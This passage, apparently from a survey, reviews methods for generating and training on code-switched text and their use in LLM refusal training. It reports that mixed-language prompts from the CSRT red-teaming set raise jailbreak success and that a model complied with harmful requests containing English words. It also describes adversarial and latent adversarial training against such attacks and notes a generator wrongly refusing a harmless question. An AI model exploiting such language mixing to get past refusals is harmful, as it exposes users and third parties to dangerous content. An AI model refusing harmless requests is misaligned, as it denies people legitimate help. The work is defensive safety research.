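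The choice of source language mattered much more. Starting from the Indian-language sentence raised fluency by 0.40 points and accuracy by 0.47. Kuwanto and colleagues suggest that models have seen far more Indian-language sentences with English words in them than the reverse. They also note that the raters were native speakers of the Indian languages and may have judged text in those languages more strictly. A developer with English safety data would probably do better to translate each request, then ask a model to mix English words into the translation.

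### Learning from mixes that people wrote

Fine-tuning on natural mixed text is a way to avoid writing rules at all. The obstacle is that a model needs pairs to learn from, with a plain sentence as input and a mixed one as output, and almost nobody has collected such pairs. Heredia, Labaka and colleagues (2025), in *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text*, made them by working backwards, since models are better at turning mixed text into English than at producing it:

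1. They took English–Spanish sentences from LINCE, a public benchmark of natural mixed text. They kept only those with at least two words in each language, so that a lone borrowing such as "tequila" wouldn't count as a switch. This cut about 95,000 training sentences to 12,933.
2. They had Command R, an open model, translate each one into plain English. On a sample of 100, two raters gave the translations 4.6 out of 5 for fluency and 4.5 for faithfulness to the original.
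3. They removed defective translations, which left 10,703 pairs, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to produce the mixed sentence from the English one.

For example, the input "i feel so stupid right now" has the target "me siento tan pendejo right now". The English inputs are synthetic, but people wrote all the targets.

Fourteen annotators then compared outputs two at a time. A system scored one point for each win and half a point for each tie, with a maximum of 1,050. The original human sentences scored 804 and the fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 573.5. When prompted with five examples, GPT-4o scored 413.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the fine-tuned one, scored 371.5.

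The annotation guidelines prioritized the presence and naturalness of switching, which counted heavily against GPT-4o. In a separate analysis of text similar to the training data, GPT-4o made the fewest errors of any system (50), but 45 of them were switching errors, typically sentences in only one language. A newer model or a firmer instruction might fix this main weakness.

The method needs natural mixed-language text to start from, which lower-resource languages often lack. Heredia and colleagues suggest that a model trained on English–Spanish might transfer to other language pairs, but they haven't tested this.

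### How natural the output is

In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 mix English with each of 12 other languages, starting from 1,000 short factual questions in English. Four of the languages (Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu) appear both in their own script and in Latin letters, which makes 16 sets. Using four instructions for each set produced 64,000 questions, which form a benchmark called CodeMixQA.

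All four instructions ask the model to act as a multilingual speaker and switch roughly a set percentage of the words while preserving the meaning. They differ only in how to switch. Native speakers rated the four versions of 100 questions per language from 1 to 5 for naturalness and for accuracy, meaning whether the sentence kept the content of the original. Winata and colleagues also had 11 models answer the questions, and the models averaged 16.9 out of 100 on the English originals.

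| Instruction | Naturalness | Accuracy | Answering models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch "by force" | 3.53 | 4.27 | 14.5 |
| Switch selectively | 3.68 | 4.22 | 14.6 |
| Switch selectively and follow English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 | 14.9 |
| Switch selectively and follow the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 | 14.4 |

Raters preferred English words in a sentence of another language, such as Korean, to the reverse, which fits Kuwanto and colleagues' result on source languages. The answering models did best on the version that people found least natural. The difference is only half a point, but it means a developer shouldn't choose a generation method by how well other models perform on the text.

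The naturalness scale has a weakness, which is that a sentence can get full marks without containing any mixing. One Spanish output that scored 5 for both naturalness and accuracy was entirely Spanish apart from a song title and the name of a music chart. The amount of mixing is easy to measure separately with the code-mixing index:

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{N - t_{\max} + P}{N}$$

where N is the number of words, t_max is the number of words in the most frequent language and P is the number of switch points. "Mujhe ek blue umbrella chahiye" has five words, three of them Hindi, and two switch points, so it scores (5 − 3 + 2)/5 = 0.8. A sentence in one language scores 0.

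For Korean, the average index was 0.60 with English grammar and 0.25 with Korean grammar, so some of the preference for Korean grammar may be a preference for less mixing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rater also preferred Hindi grammar, where the index was higher (0.54, against 0.35 with English grammar). Annotators for Spanish also found that naturalness depended on one language supplying the structure of the whole clause rather than on how many words were foreign.

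The scores for individual languages are less reliable, since nine of the 12 languages had only one rater. When the model was told to use the other language's grammar, naturalness was 4.93 for Hindi in its own script but 2.70 for Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia. The Toba Batak rater's averages for naturalness and accuracy were almost identical under every instruction, which suggests that this person didn't judge the two separately. Still, such low scores on both measures suggest that the model may do poorly in languages for which it had little training text.

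The annotators' comments describe several kinds of failure:

- In French, GPT-5.2 often switched single articles, prepositions or auxiliary verbs, which bilinguals rarely do.
- In Italian, it sometimes kept the English "did" and followed it with an Italian infinitive, which is ungrammatical.
- In Bengali and Chinese, the mixing became less natural as sentences became more complex.
- In Hindi, it often used Hindi script where people would normally romanize.
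- In Urdu, some outputs were still entirely in English, and others answered the question when they should have rewritten it.

The model also didn't always follow the instruction about grammar. In one example, the version that should have had French grammar began "On which U.S. station de télévision did the série", which has English grammar with French nouns.

### Filtering the output

One way to address these failures is to discard the worst sentences. Sravani and Mamidi (2023), in *Enhancing Code-mixed Text Generation Using Synthetic Data Filtering in Neural Machine Translation*, collected human judgements of synthetic sentences and used them to train filters that pick out the natural ones. They then fine-tuned two translation models on the filtered text, and both outperformed existing systems at generating mixed Hindi–English. According to Gupta and colleagues, the smaller filtered set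 also did significantly better than the full synthetic corpus. This supports choosing quality over quantity for producing natural mixed text, but it is weaker evidence about safety training, which has a different goal. Qin and colleagues improved performance on ordinary tasks using unnatural mixtures of five languages. Mazumder and Anil found no controlled study, in text or speech, that relates the quality of generated mixtures to later gains.

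Filtering also requires a way to judge quality, and automatic scores do this poorly. Heredia and colleagues tested BLEU, BERTScore and chrF, which score a sentence by its similarity to a reference. None had a correlation above 0.09 with human preferences. On texts unlike the training data, copying the English input unchanged got a BLEU score of 41.5, while the best real system got 15.7. These measures give high scores to any sentence that matches the English half of the reference.

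A language model judges mixed-language text better than the older kinds of score do, but its agreement with people is still limited. GPT-4o's verdicts correlated at 0.35 with human preferences. It ranked the two prompted models just below the human text, whereas people ranked them last, probably because GPT-4o gave high ratings to fluent sentences even if they contained no switching. Kuwanto and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.5 for GPT-4o-mini, against 0.29 at best for the older scores. A reasonable filter would combine a model's verdict with a minimum code-mixing index, which removes the unmixed sentences that the model tends to rate highly. Human judgements on a few thousand sentences, as in Sravani and Mamidi's work, are probably still the best basis for filtering.

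### Generating harmful requests

Refusal training needs harmful requests in mixed language, but a generator that has itself had refusal training may decline to rewrite a dangerous request or may return a milder one. CodeMixQA contains an example of such a refusal, although the question was harmless. Using their "by force" instruction, Winata and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to mix Urdu into a question asking the name of the woman linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. The model replied in Urdu that it couldn't answer because she might be a private individual. It rewrote the question normally under the other three instructions.

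One example can't show how common this is. Heredia, Kuwanto, Winata and their colleagues all worked with ordinary sentences or factual questions, so their results don't include a refusal rate for harmful sentences or questions. We can only infer the consequences from how refusal training works.

Outright refusals are easy to find and delete, but deleting them may bias the data. If the generator refuses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, these will probably include many of the most dangerous ones, leaving too few of those in the training set.

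Softened requests are harder to notice. If the generator rewrites "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" as a Hindi–English question about which foods are poisonous to dogs, the original refusal is now paired with an ordinary question from a dog owner, and the example teaches over-refusal. If the generator softens 100 of the 900 requests that it does rewrite, about 11% of the mixed-language refusal examples will be mislabelled.

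Models can also change the meaning by accident. One of Heredia and colleagues' fine-tuned models turned "I wasn't happy because they got hurt" into "i wasn't happy because me dolieron", roughly "because they hurt me". An error like this about who harmed whom could change whether a request is dangerous.

Some standard techniques are also unsuitable for this kind of data. Gupta and colleagues list toxicity removal among the automatic checks for synthetic text, but here it would delete the harmful requests the developer needs. The noun rule would leave the dangerous word ("poison") in English, as a missing dictionary entry would.

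A developer could instead run these checks on each mixed request:

1. Confirm that it contains both languages, because an unchanged English copy will pass every test of meaning. One of the Chinese outputs in CodeMixQA was such a copy and scored 5 for accuracy.
2. Translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. The ratings of Heredia and colleagues' translations suggest that models do this step well, at least for Spanish.
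3. Have a model or a safety classifier label the original and the back-translation as harmful or harmless, and set aside any request whose label has changed.
4. Have a native speaker read the requests that were set aside, along with a random sample of the rest.

The back-translation is an imperfect check, because the translating model could also soften a request, or infer the intended meaning of a badly mixed sentence and so hide the error.

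A generator without refusal training may also help. The best system in Heredia and colleagues' comparison was a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to act as a chat assistant and so is less likely to refuse. It would need natural or carefully corrected examples to learn from. Native speakers corrected the mixed prompts of Akinode and colleagues, but doing that for a training set of tens of thousands of requests would cost far more, so most developers would have to have people read only the sample and the disputed cases.

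## Mixing languages in pretraining and instruction tuning

The dictionary methods added mixed-language text at the last stage, when developers fine-tuned a model for one task. Developers can also add it earlier, in pretraining, where a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text, or in instruction tuning, where it learns to follow requests from example answers. A benefit gained at these stages should reach every task the model later performs. Nearly all the studies of this kind measure abilities such as reading comprehension, knowledge and translation, and only one includes a small safety test.

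### Hiding words near switch points

Encoders such as mBERT learn by masked language modelling, in which a program hides about 15% of the tokens in a sentence at random and the model has to guess them. Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Pretraining Techniques for Code-Switched NLP*, wanted to get more out of the small amount of natural mixed text that exists, so they changed which words the program hides. Their method, SwitchMLM, hides only words that stand next to a switch point. One of their examples is:

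> Laptop mere bag me rakha hai.

The sentence "Laptop mere bag me rakha hai" means "The laptop is in my bag", or word for word, "laptop my bag in kept is". "Laptop" and "bag" are English and the rest is Hindi, so the first four words all border a switch. SwitchMLM never hides "rakha" and "hai", which don't. To guess "bag", the model has to work out from the surrounding Hindi words that an English noun belongs there. To guess "me" (in), it has to follow an English noun with the right Hindi postposition. If words were hidden at random, on average a third of them would be "rakha" or "hai", which the model can largely predict from Hindi alone. Because fewer words are eligible, SwitchMLM hides 25 to 35% of the eligible ones to keep the overall share near 15%.

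SwitchMLM requires a language label for every word, and these labels are hard to get for romanized text. FreqMLM, a substitute from the same paper, compares each word's relative frequency in a large collection of English text and a large collection of text in the other language, then assigns the word to the language where it is more common. On Hindi–English text, it correctly labeled about 82% of the Hindi words and 83% of the English ones. It works less well when the collections mix languages. The Malayalam collection contained so many English words that Das and colleagues had to replace it with a word list.

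mBERT was pretrained further on 34,000 to 185,000 naturally occurring mixed-language sentences per language pair, then fine-tuned for two tasks. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Test | No extra pretraining | Random hiding | SwitchMLM | FreqMLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Hindi–English | 62.1 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| Sentiment, Hindi–English | 67.3 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| Sentiment, Spanish–English | 60.8 | 62.2 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
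| Sentiment, Tamil–English | 69.8 | 74.9 | no labels | 77.1 |
| Sentiment, Malayalam–English | 76.4 | 76.7 | no labels | 76.5 |

The large question-answering gain is uncertain because that test has only 54 questions, and scores varied by several points between runs even after Das and colleagues dropped the two worst of ten. The sentiment gains are based on more data but are mostly about one point. Pretraining on more text helped more than improving how words were hidden. A version of mBERT that other researchers had pretrained on 52.9 million mixed-language sentences from Twitter scored 71.4 on Hindi–English sentiment, while the best method from Das and colleagues scored 69.3 with 185,000 sentences from the same collection.

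Das and colleagues also tested what the new objective had taught the model by training a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal activations, which words stand at a language boundary. The classifier did better with activations from both the SwitchMLM model and the model trained with random hiding than with the latter's alone, so the SwitchMLM model held more information about where languages change. In the random-hiding model, the ninth of the 12 layers held more of this information than the last. Adding a shortcut from the ninth layer to the output raised that model's Hindi–English sentiment score from 67.7 to 68.4, the same score SwitchMLM reached without a shortcut.

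Sheth and colleagues describe CMLFormer, a 2025 model whose pretraining also centres on switch points and which did better on Hindi–English benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues advise developers never to hide words at random in mixed text, but gains of about a point are too small to support such strong advice. Das and colleagues did not test on single-language text. Their results show that training on natural mixed text helps models handle natural mixed text, but most developers who use augmentation want it to improve performance in single languages such as Swahili or Korean.

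### SynCS and the value of a mixed token

Chat models learn by predicting the next word, so a rule about which words to hide doesn't apply to them. Researchers have instead changed the training text. According to Mazumder and Anil, this approach also has roots in encoders. Alternating language modelling, a 2020 method, used mixed-language sentences built from translated pairs for pretraining, and it beat XLM's translation-based pretraining on machine translation and XNLI.

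SynCS (2025), short for synthetic code-switching, applies the idea to pretraining a language model from scratch. It starts with the code-switching that web text already contains. In FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, a page on the Spring Festival mentions "Putting up Spring Couplet (贴春联)". This is an annotation, because the Chinese stands beside the English it translates. Elsewhere, an English classroom exercise lists words for a razor, a dictionary and a mirror only in Chinese, which is a replacement. Writers annotate or replace both single words and whole sentences, which makes four types.

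SynCS generates code-switched text in bulk, mixing languages at both the word and sentence level. Word-level mixing probably helps the model learn to predict one language from nearby words in the other, while sentence-level mixing probably helps it learn to carry a topic across languages, with each sentence keeping its own grammar.

*Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (Asano, Baek and Yamasaki, 2026) uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards but large enough for this kind of comparison. The data for the main experiment consisted of 60 billion tokens of English, 600 million tokens of Chinese and up to 2 billion synthetic mixed tokens. Chinese made up about 1% of the ordinary text, a share similar to that of many languages in real pretraining data. The researchers also ran the scaling test in Romanian and Bengali, which have much less text available than Chinese.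 Each mixture combined English with one other language.

The SynCS researchers claim that mixed text is worth about 20 times as much single-language text. A ratio of this kind is an exchange rate between two ways of improving the same score. If S tokens of mixed text raise the score on, say, Chinese questions by some amount, and it takes M extra tokens of plain Chinese to raise it equally far, then the ratio is

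$$R = \frac{M}{S}$$

If 100 million mixed tokens did as much good as 2 billion more tokens of Chinese, R would be 20.

Such a rate holds only near the point where somebody measured it. At 20 to 1, the full 2 billion mixed tokens would be worth 40 billion tokens of Chinese, two thirds as much as all the English in the corpus. A model trained on that much Chinese would be close to fully bilingual, and it is hard to believe that a few mixed sentences per page could achieve this. More likely, the first mixed tokens provide most of the benefit by linking Chinese words to English ones the model already knows, and later tokens repeat those links. The ratio should also be highest when the language is scarce, since the model then learns word meanings slowly from plain text. I would not expect a ratio anywhere near 20 in a corpus where Chinese already made up a fifth of the text.

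The exchange rate also doesn't account for where the tokens come from. The generator of the mixed text must already write the language well, which is easy to arrange for Chinese. If no existing model writes the language well, the new model would learn the generator's mistakes from the mixed text. Mixing also can't supply facts that appear only in the scarce language, because the content of a mixed sentence comes from whatever text the generator started with.

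Researchers also disagree about which part of two-language text produces the benefit. Mazumder and Anil cite Shao and colleagues (2026), who removed documents containing two languages from pretraining data. BLEU scores for translation fell by 56%, but Shao and colleagues traced the loss to parallel text, which gives the same content in both languages, rather than to code-switched text. This doesn't directly contradict SynCS, since it concerns translation and text that people wrote. But "Spring Couplet (贴春联)" is in effect a two-word parallel text, and a synthetic mix made by translating some of the words contains similar information. Some of the benefit that researchers credit to mixing may come from having translations in the data.

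### A curriculum from mixed to single-language text

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs*, start from a finished model and continue its pretraining in a new language. They took the order of training from the way people learn a second language, dropping foreign words into their own sentences first and speaking the new language fluently last. Their main experiment adapts Qwen 2, an open model trained mostly on English and Chinese, to Korean in three stages of a billion tokens each:

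1. Word-level mixes of Korean and English, which GPT-4o writes from pairs of translated sentences.
2. Sentence-level mixes, in which each sentence continues the text and doesn't translate the one before it.
3. Single-language text, half of it Korean and half English. The English is there to stop the model from forgetting what it knew.

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2, the curriculum scored 54.1% on K-MMLU, a set of Korean exam questions, compared with 49.8% for continued training on plain Korean and English and 46.5% for the original model. On CLIcK, which tests knowledge of Korean language and culture, it scored 64.6%, compared with 55.1% and 44.2%. English scores fell under every kind of training, including the curriculum. When Yoo and colleagues asked the same questions in both languages, the original model answered 26.7% of them correctly in English but wrongly in Korean. Continued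 training on plain Korean and English reduced this share to 22.4%, and the curriculum reduced it to 20.6%.

To find out which stages mattered, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 on different combinations of the data. The translation column gives COMET scores, which are automatic ratings of translation quality.

| Training text | K-MMLU | CLIcK | English to Korean translation |
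|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.9 | 27.1 | 52.4 |
| Plain Korean and English | 29.0 | 33.9 | 55.0 |
| Word-level mixes | 37.8 | 42.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentence-level mixes | 34.7 | 40.1 | 54.7 |
| Word-level and sentence-level mixes | 35.9 | 41.5 | 55.7 |
| Word-level mixes and plain text | 38.6 | 44.0 | 59.2 |
| All three, random order | 38.5 | 44.1 | 61.2 |
| All three, in curriculum order | 39.1 | 44.3 | 63.8 |

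Guessing would score 25% on both exams, so the small model began with almost no usable Korean. Plain text barely raised its K-MMLU score, while word-level mixes alone added ten points. This is the clearest result in the paper. The order of the stages contributed far less. In the last two rows, which use the same data, the curriculum beat random order by only 0.6 points on K-MMLU and 0.2 on CLIcK. It helped more with translation, by 2.6 points into Korean and 3.7 into English.

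Yoo and colleagues compared their curriculum only with random order. Progressive Code-Switching, which raises the share of replaced words step by step, did nearly as well in reverse, and a reversed curriculum might do so here too. The exam scores also give little support for the sentence-level stage. Adding sentence-level mixes to word-level ones lowered K-MMLU from 37.8 to 35.9, and when the data was in random order, adding them to word-level mixes and plain text made no difference. They did improve translation. A developer with a small budget could probably skip that stage and keep most of the benefit.

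The pattern held in other languages and models. On a translated version of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the curriculum beat plain text by 4.2 points in Japanese, 10.5 in Korean and 7.9 in Indonesian. In Korean it also beat plain text by 5.9 points with Gemma 2 and 7.1 with Phi 3.5, two other small open models. Yoo and colleagues didn't test languages with very little text, such as Javanese or Hausa, and say this needs further work.

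Yoo and colleagues kept the mixed text at 2 billion tokens and raised the amount of single-language text from 1 billion to 8 billion. Models trained with the curriculum and less single-language text beat conventionally trained models with more of it, so here too mixed tokens were worth more than single-language ones. But the advantage in Korean shrank as the amount of single-language text grew, as would be expected if the SynCS ratio depends on how scarce that text is.

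As with the SynCS result, these gains could come partly from translated content. The generator worked from sentence pairs, but the ablation doesn't include training on those same pairs as ordinary parallel text, with each sentence next to its translation, so we can't tell how much the mixing itself added.

### Mixing the examples in instruction tuning

Instruction examples usually have a part that states the task and a part that holds the material. COMMIT, a 2024 method that Gupta and colleagues recommend, keeps the first in English and mixes languages only in the second. An example might be:

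> Decide whether this review is positive or negative: "Kahani acchi thi, but the ending was weak."

The mixed half means "The story was good". Because the task is in English, the model can't misunderstand it, and anything it learns about Hindi comes from the review.

This design is difficult to carry over to refusal training, although none of these studies tried. A request such as "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" has no separate material to mix, because the instruction itself is the dangerous part. A developer could put the request inside an English frame, such as "Reply to the following message", and mix only the request. But a bilingual user will type the mixed request without that frame, and the model might learn to refuse only when the frame is present.

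Asano and colleagues at the University of Tokyo mixed languages throughout each example, including the question. They also tested whether using more than two languages helps, which CoSDA-ML had tried with encoders but SynCS and the curriculum had not. They had GPT-4o mini write about 200,000 multiple-choice reading questions from 50,000 English texts, then translate the questions into Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Each mixed example combines the four versions of one question. In one example, the passage starts in English and continues in Japanese, Korean and then Chinese, followed by a question in Korean with answer options in Chinese. All the options for a question are in the same language, and the order of languages rotates from example to example.

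This method needs no dictionary, word alignment or grammar instructions, because every sentence is a complete translation. Wrong word senses and incorrect inflections are therefore much less of a problem. However, Asano and colleagues checked only 20 translations by hand.

For comparison, they trained on the same number of examples, each in a single language. The main model was Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. They tested it on MMLU and on Belebele, a reading test that experts translated into many languages. The scores are averaged across English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese and over three runs, and every test question is in one language.

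| Languages in training | Belebele, separate | Belebele, mixed | Gain on MMLU | Gain on Belebele with Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Japanese | 74.4 | 76.2 | not tested | not tested |
| English, Korean | 74.7 | 76.4 | not tested | not tested |
| English, Chinese | 75.7 | 76.2 | not tested | not tested |
| English, Japanese, Korean | 73.5 | 77.0 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English, Japanese, Chinese | 74.8 | 76.9 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
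| English, Korean, Chinese | 71.8 | 76.9 | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| All four | 73.5 | 78.1 | +1.7 | +0.8 |

Before any of this training, Gemma-2-2B scored 29.8 on Belebele, close to the 25 expected from guessing. Most of the improvement came from training on this kind of question, regardless of language, and mixing languages added another 0.4 to 5.2 points.

The gain from mixing seems to grow with the number of languages, but much of the growth comes from the comparison models getting worse. With separate examples, the best two-language model scored 75.7 and the four-language model 73.5. With mixed examples, the scores rose only from 76.4 to 78.1. The largest gain, 5.2 points, occurs where the comparison score is lowest. Asano and colleagues describe the comparison data as blocks, with all the English examples first and each other language after it. If the training software kept that order, the model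 could have lost some of its English before training ended, which would exaggerate the benefit of mixing.

Mixing two languages in training may also improve performance in other languages, but the evidence is weak. In training on English and Japanese, mixing the two raised the Korean score by 2.0 points and the Chinese score by 1.9, although neither language was in the data. The variation between runs was about as large as these gains, and mixing English with Chinese did not raise the Korean score.

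With Qwen2-1.5B, the gains are close to zero, and one is slightly negative. Its separate-language scores were about the same as Gemma's, so it had as much room to improve. Asano and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the model and the languages. They also note that multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model writes better answers. The method takes little compute or data to try. Training took about an hour on four GPUs and used roughly 25 million tokens of source text, a fortieth of one stage of the Korean curriculum.

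### A safety test of the curriculum

Both the curriculum and the multilingual mixing improved scores on plain single-language text, so the benefits of mixed training can extend beyond mixed-language text, at least for ability. The only safety figures come from Yoo and colleagues, who tested two of their small Qwen 2 models, one trained on plain Korean and English and one on the curriculum. They gave both models harmful prompts in English and Korean from MultiJail, and mixed-language prompts from CSRT, a red-teaming set. GPT-4o judged the answers and scored how well the model had understood each prompt.

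| Prompts | Attack success rate, plain → curriculum | Refusal rate, plain → curriculum | Comprehension, plain → curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.3 → 27.0 | 82.0 → 82.4 | 90.1 → 90.4 |
| Korean | 34.8 → 34.1 | 71.5 → 72.8 | 84.7 → 86.7 |
| Mixed | 38.6 → 35.2 | 68.2 → 70.1 | 80.3 → 85.4 |

Attack success fell sizeably only on mixed prompts, which resemble the training data. Yoo and colleagues generated their word-level training text with an instruction adapted from the paper that introduced CSRT. Attack success fell by 0.7 points on plain Korean and rose by 0.7 points in English, so neither change is likely to mean much. The attack success and refusal rates for English add up to more than 100%, so the judge must have scored them separately, and small differences in either are hard to interpret.

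The comprehension scores are more encouraging. English words helped Gemini 3.1 understand harmful requests in African languages, and it then complied with many of them. With the curriculum, comprehension of mixed prompts rose by five points while attack success fell. The curriculum used ordinary text with no example refusals, so the model was probably applying refusals it had already learned to requests it now understood better. That can only work for a model that refuses reliably in at least one language, and this model still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the English prompts.

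## Adversarial training on mixed-language examples

Dictionary replacement and the curriculum of Yoo and colleagues both mix languages without checking which mixtures the model gets wrong. Adversarial training searches for those mixtures and trains on them. Let M(x) be the mixed versions of a sentence x that keep its meaning, y the right answer, and L the loss, a number that grows as a model with parameters θ gets further from that answer. Random mixing looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss,

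$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim M(x)} \, L(\theta; x', y)$$

while adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst mixture:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x' \in M(x)} L(\theta; x', y)$$

A program searches for the language mixture with the highest loss, and the developer trains the model on it. The search then repeats, because training changes which mixtures the model handles worst. Progressive Code-Switching does nearly the opposite, starting with the words that matter least to the answer.

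A model's average accuracy on mixed-language sentences can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. If a model gets 75% of random mixtures right and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all of 20 mixtures of the same sentence right is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Real errors aren't independent, but a good score on random mixtures is still weak evidence that a model will hold up against someone who keeps rewording a request.

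### What the worst mixtures cost in accuracy

In *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, Tan and Joty (2021) tested models on XNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced phrases in English sentences with their counterparts from translations of the same sentences, choosing the replacements that raised the loss most. One model correctly judged that "We didn't know where the people were traveling to" follows from "We didn't know where they were going". It changed its answer to "neutral" when the first sentence became "We didn't know where les gens allaient".

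The table shows accuracy for four multilingual encoders. The single-language column averages 15 languages.

| Model | Single-language text | Random mixtures | Worst mixtures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.9 | 75.0 | 8.2 |
| XLM-R base | 74.1 | 65.2 | 3.5 |
| mBERT | 65.7 | 59.2 | 4.5 |
| Unicoder | 73.7 | 65.6 | 3.6 |

The worst-case scores are below the 33% that guessing would get because the search uses the right answer to pick a version that the model gets wrong, so XLM-R large's 8% doesn't mean that it understood almost nothing. On question answering, where Tan and Joty mixed only the question, the model's F1 fell from 75.6 to 35.3.

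These figures come from mixtures of up to 15 languages, which hardly anyone would write. XLM-R base kept an accuracy of 49.0% when French was the only added language, and 12.5% when Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese were all added. Writing the Hindi words of English–Hindi mixtures in Latin letters also lowered XLM-R large's accuracy, from 61.4% to 42.0%.

Tan and Joty suggest that accuracy on the worst mixtures could serve as a lower bound for accuracy on real mixed text. But the bound applies only to the kinds of text the search covers. The Hindi result shows that a change of script alone can lower accuracy by 19 points, and real mixtures also contain slang and inconsistent spelling.

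### A cheaper training method

Full adversarial training would have been expensive. The search took 60 to 90 minutes on eight GPUs for 5,010 sentence pairs, so a single pass over the 392,702 training pairs would have taken three to five days. Tan and Joty used a shortcut, which they call code-mixed adversarial training:

1. Count how often each language appears in the mixtures that fooled the model.
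2. For each English training example, draw two languages, favouring those with high counts, and translate the example into both.
3. Replace each phrase with a counterpart from the translations with probability 0.5.
4. Make nine such mixtures per example and train once on these and the originals. This takes about as many steps as training ten times on the originals.

These steps don't include a search for the highest loss. Apart from the weighting of the languages, the method is random mixing, and it is closer to CoSDA-ML than to the worst-case formula. Tan and Joty didn't compare it with training on the worst mixtures or with an unweighted choice of languages, so their results don't show how much the adversarial part contributed. They did compare it with training on full translations into the same languages. The table gives XLM-R base's accuracy after each kind of training.

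| Test | English only | Full translations | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language text, 15 languages | 74.1 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| The two sentences in different languages | 66.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| Worst mixtures for the English-only model | 3.5 | 29.4 | 50.2 |
| New search, 15 languages | 3.5 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| New search, English and Swahili | 38.5 | 50.5 | 58.6 |
| New search, English and Filipino | 37.0 | 44.4 | 49.1 |
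| New search, English, Filipino and Indonesian | 24.8 | 33.2 | 38.2 |

Training on mixed-language examples raised accuracy from 3.5% to 50.2% on the mixtures that had fooled the English-only model. When Tan and Joty repeated the search against the trained model, its accuracy on the new mixtures was only 12.6%. A safety team that retests a model only on the prompts that used to defeat it could similarly overestimate its robustness.

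Some of the robustness carried over to languages left out of training. Accuracy on English–Filipino mixtures rose by 12 points, even though Filipino belongs to a language family that XNLI doesn't cover. Translations alone produced 7 of those points. The gain for Swahili, which was in the training data, was 20 points.

On single-language text, training on mixtures scored three points higher than English-only training but no higher than training on full translations. All 15 test languages had also been in the training data, and Tan and Joty didn't test plain Filipino or Indonesian. Training on mixtures had a clearer advantage when the two sentences of a pair were in different languages. Tan and Joty attribute this to the other models relying on words that the two sentences share, a shortcut that training on mixtures makes less useful.

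### Searching can find the wrong translations

Adilazuarda, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *IndoRobusta*, came closer to the original idea by targeting the model's weak points. They hid each word of an Indonesian sentence in turn to see how much the model's prediction depended on it, translated the most important words into English, Javanese, Sundanese or Malay, and trained on the results in three ways. IndoBERT base, an Indonesian encoder, had the following accuracy on a sentiment test:

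| Training data | Plain Indonesian | Mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain only | 91.0 | about 88 |
| Mixtures only | 45.1 | 93.5 |
| Plain first, then mixtures | 89.8 | 92.7 |
| Both together | 92.5 | 90.7 |

Training only on mixtures halved accuracy on plain Indonesian. Training on mixtures and plain Indonesian together raised it by 0.05 to 2.6 points for all five models and both tasks. A developer who adds adversarial mixtures to safety data should therefore keep the single-language examples in the same training run. The mixed test sentences came from the same procedure as the training ones, so the last column doesn't measure accuracy on mixtures that people write.

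Adilazuarda and colleagues note that Google Translate sometimes mistranslated ambiguous words, changing the meaning of a sentence. Such errors are a bigger problem for adversarial training than for random mixing, because a mistranslation that changes the right answer also raises the loss, so the search will select for it. In the earlier example, a dictionary turned "arms" into "brazos" (limbs) 20% of the time in a request to buy weapons. A search for the version the model is least likely to refuse would choose "brazos" far more often, since asking to buy limbs doesn't sound like a request for weapons. Tan and Joty reduced such errors by accepting a dictionary word only if it also appeared in a full translation of the sentence. Refusal training would need at least that check, and preferably a native speaker's review of the highest-loss examples.

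### Perturbing activations instead of words

Another approach changes the model's word vectors and leaves the text as it is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *kk2018 at SemEval-2020 Task 9*, added small worst-case changes to the word vectors of XLM-R while training it on about 14,000 Hindi–English tweets labelled by sentiment. Its F1 on unseen tweets rose from 0.718 to between 0.731 and 0.735, depending on the size of the changes. The gain is small, but the test used natural mixed text, which is rare in this literature. The training tweets were also natural, so the method made better use of existing mixed data.

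Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the idea to refusals, changing the activations in the model's middle layers. Write the model as two parts, f, which turns a request x into activations, and g, which turns those into an answer. Training alternates between two steps. With the model fixed, a program finds the small change δ that makes a harmful answer most likely:

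$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\; y_{\text{harmful}}\big)$$

Then, with that change in place, the developer updates the model to give a refusal:

$$\min_{\theta} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\; y_{\text{refusal}}\big)$$

The limit ε keeps the altered activations close to those of the real request. Because activations vary continuously, the program can follow the gradient of the loss instead of trying words one at a time. When it also changed the word vectors, the method needed about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while a method that searched for adversarial text needed over 6,500 times as much.

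### MULBERE

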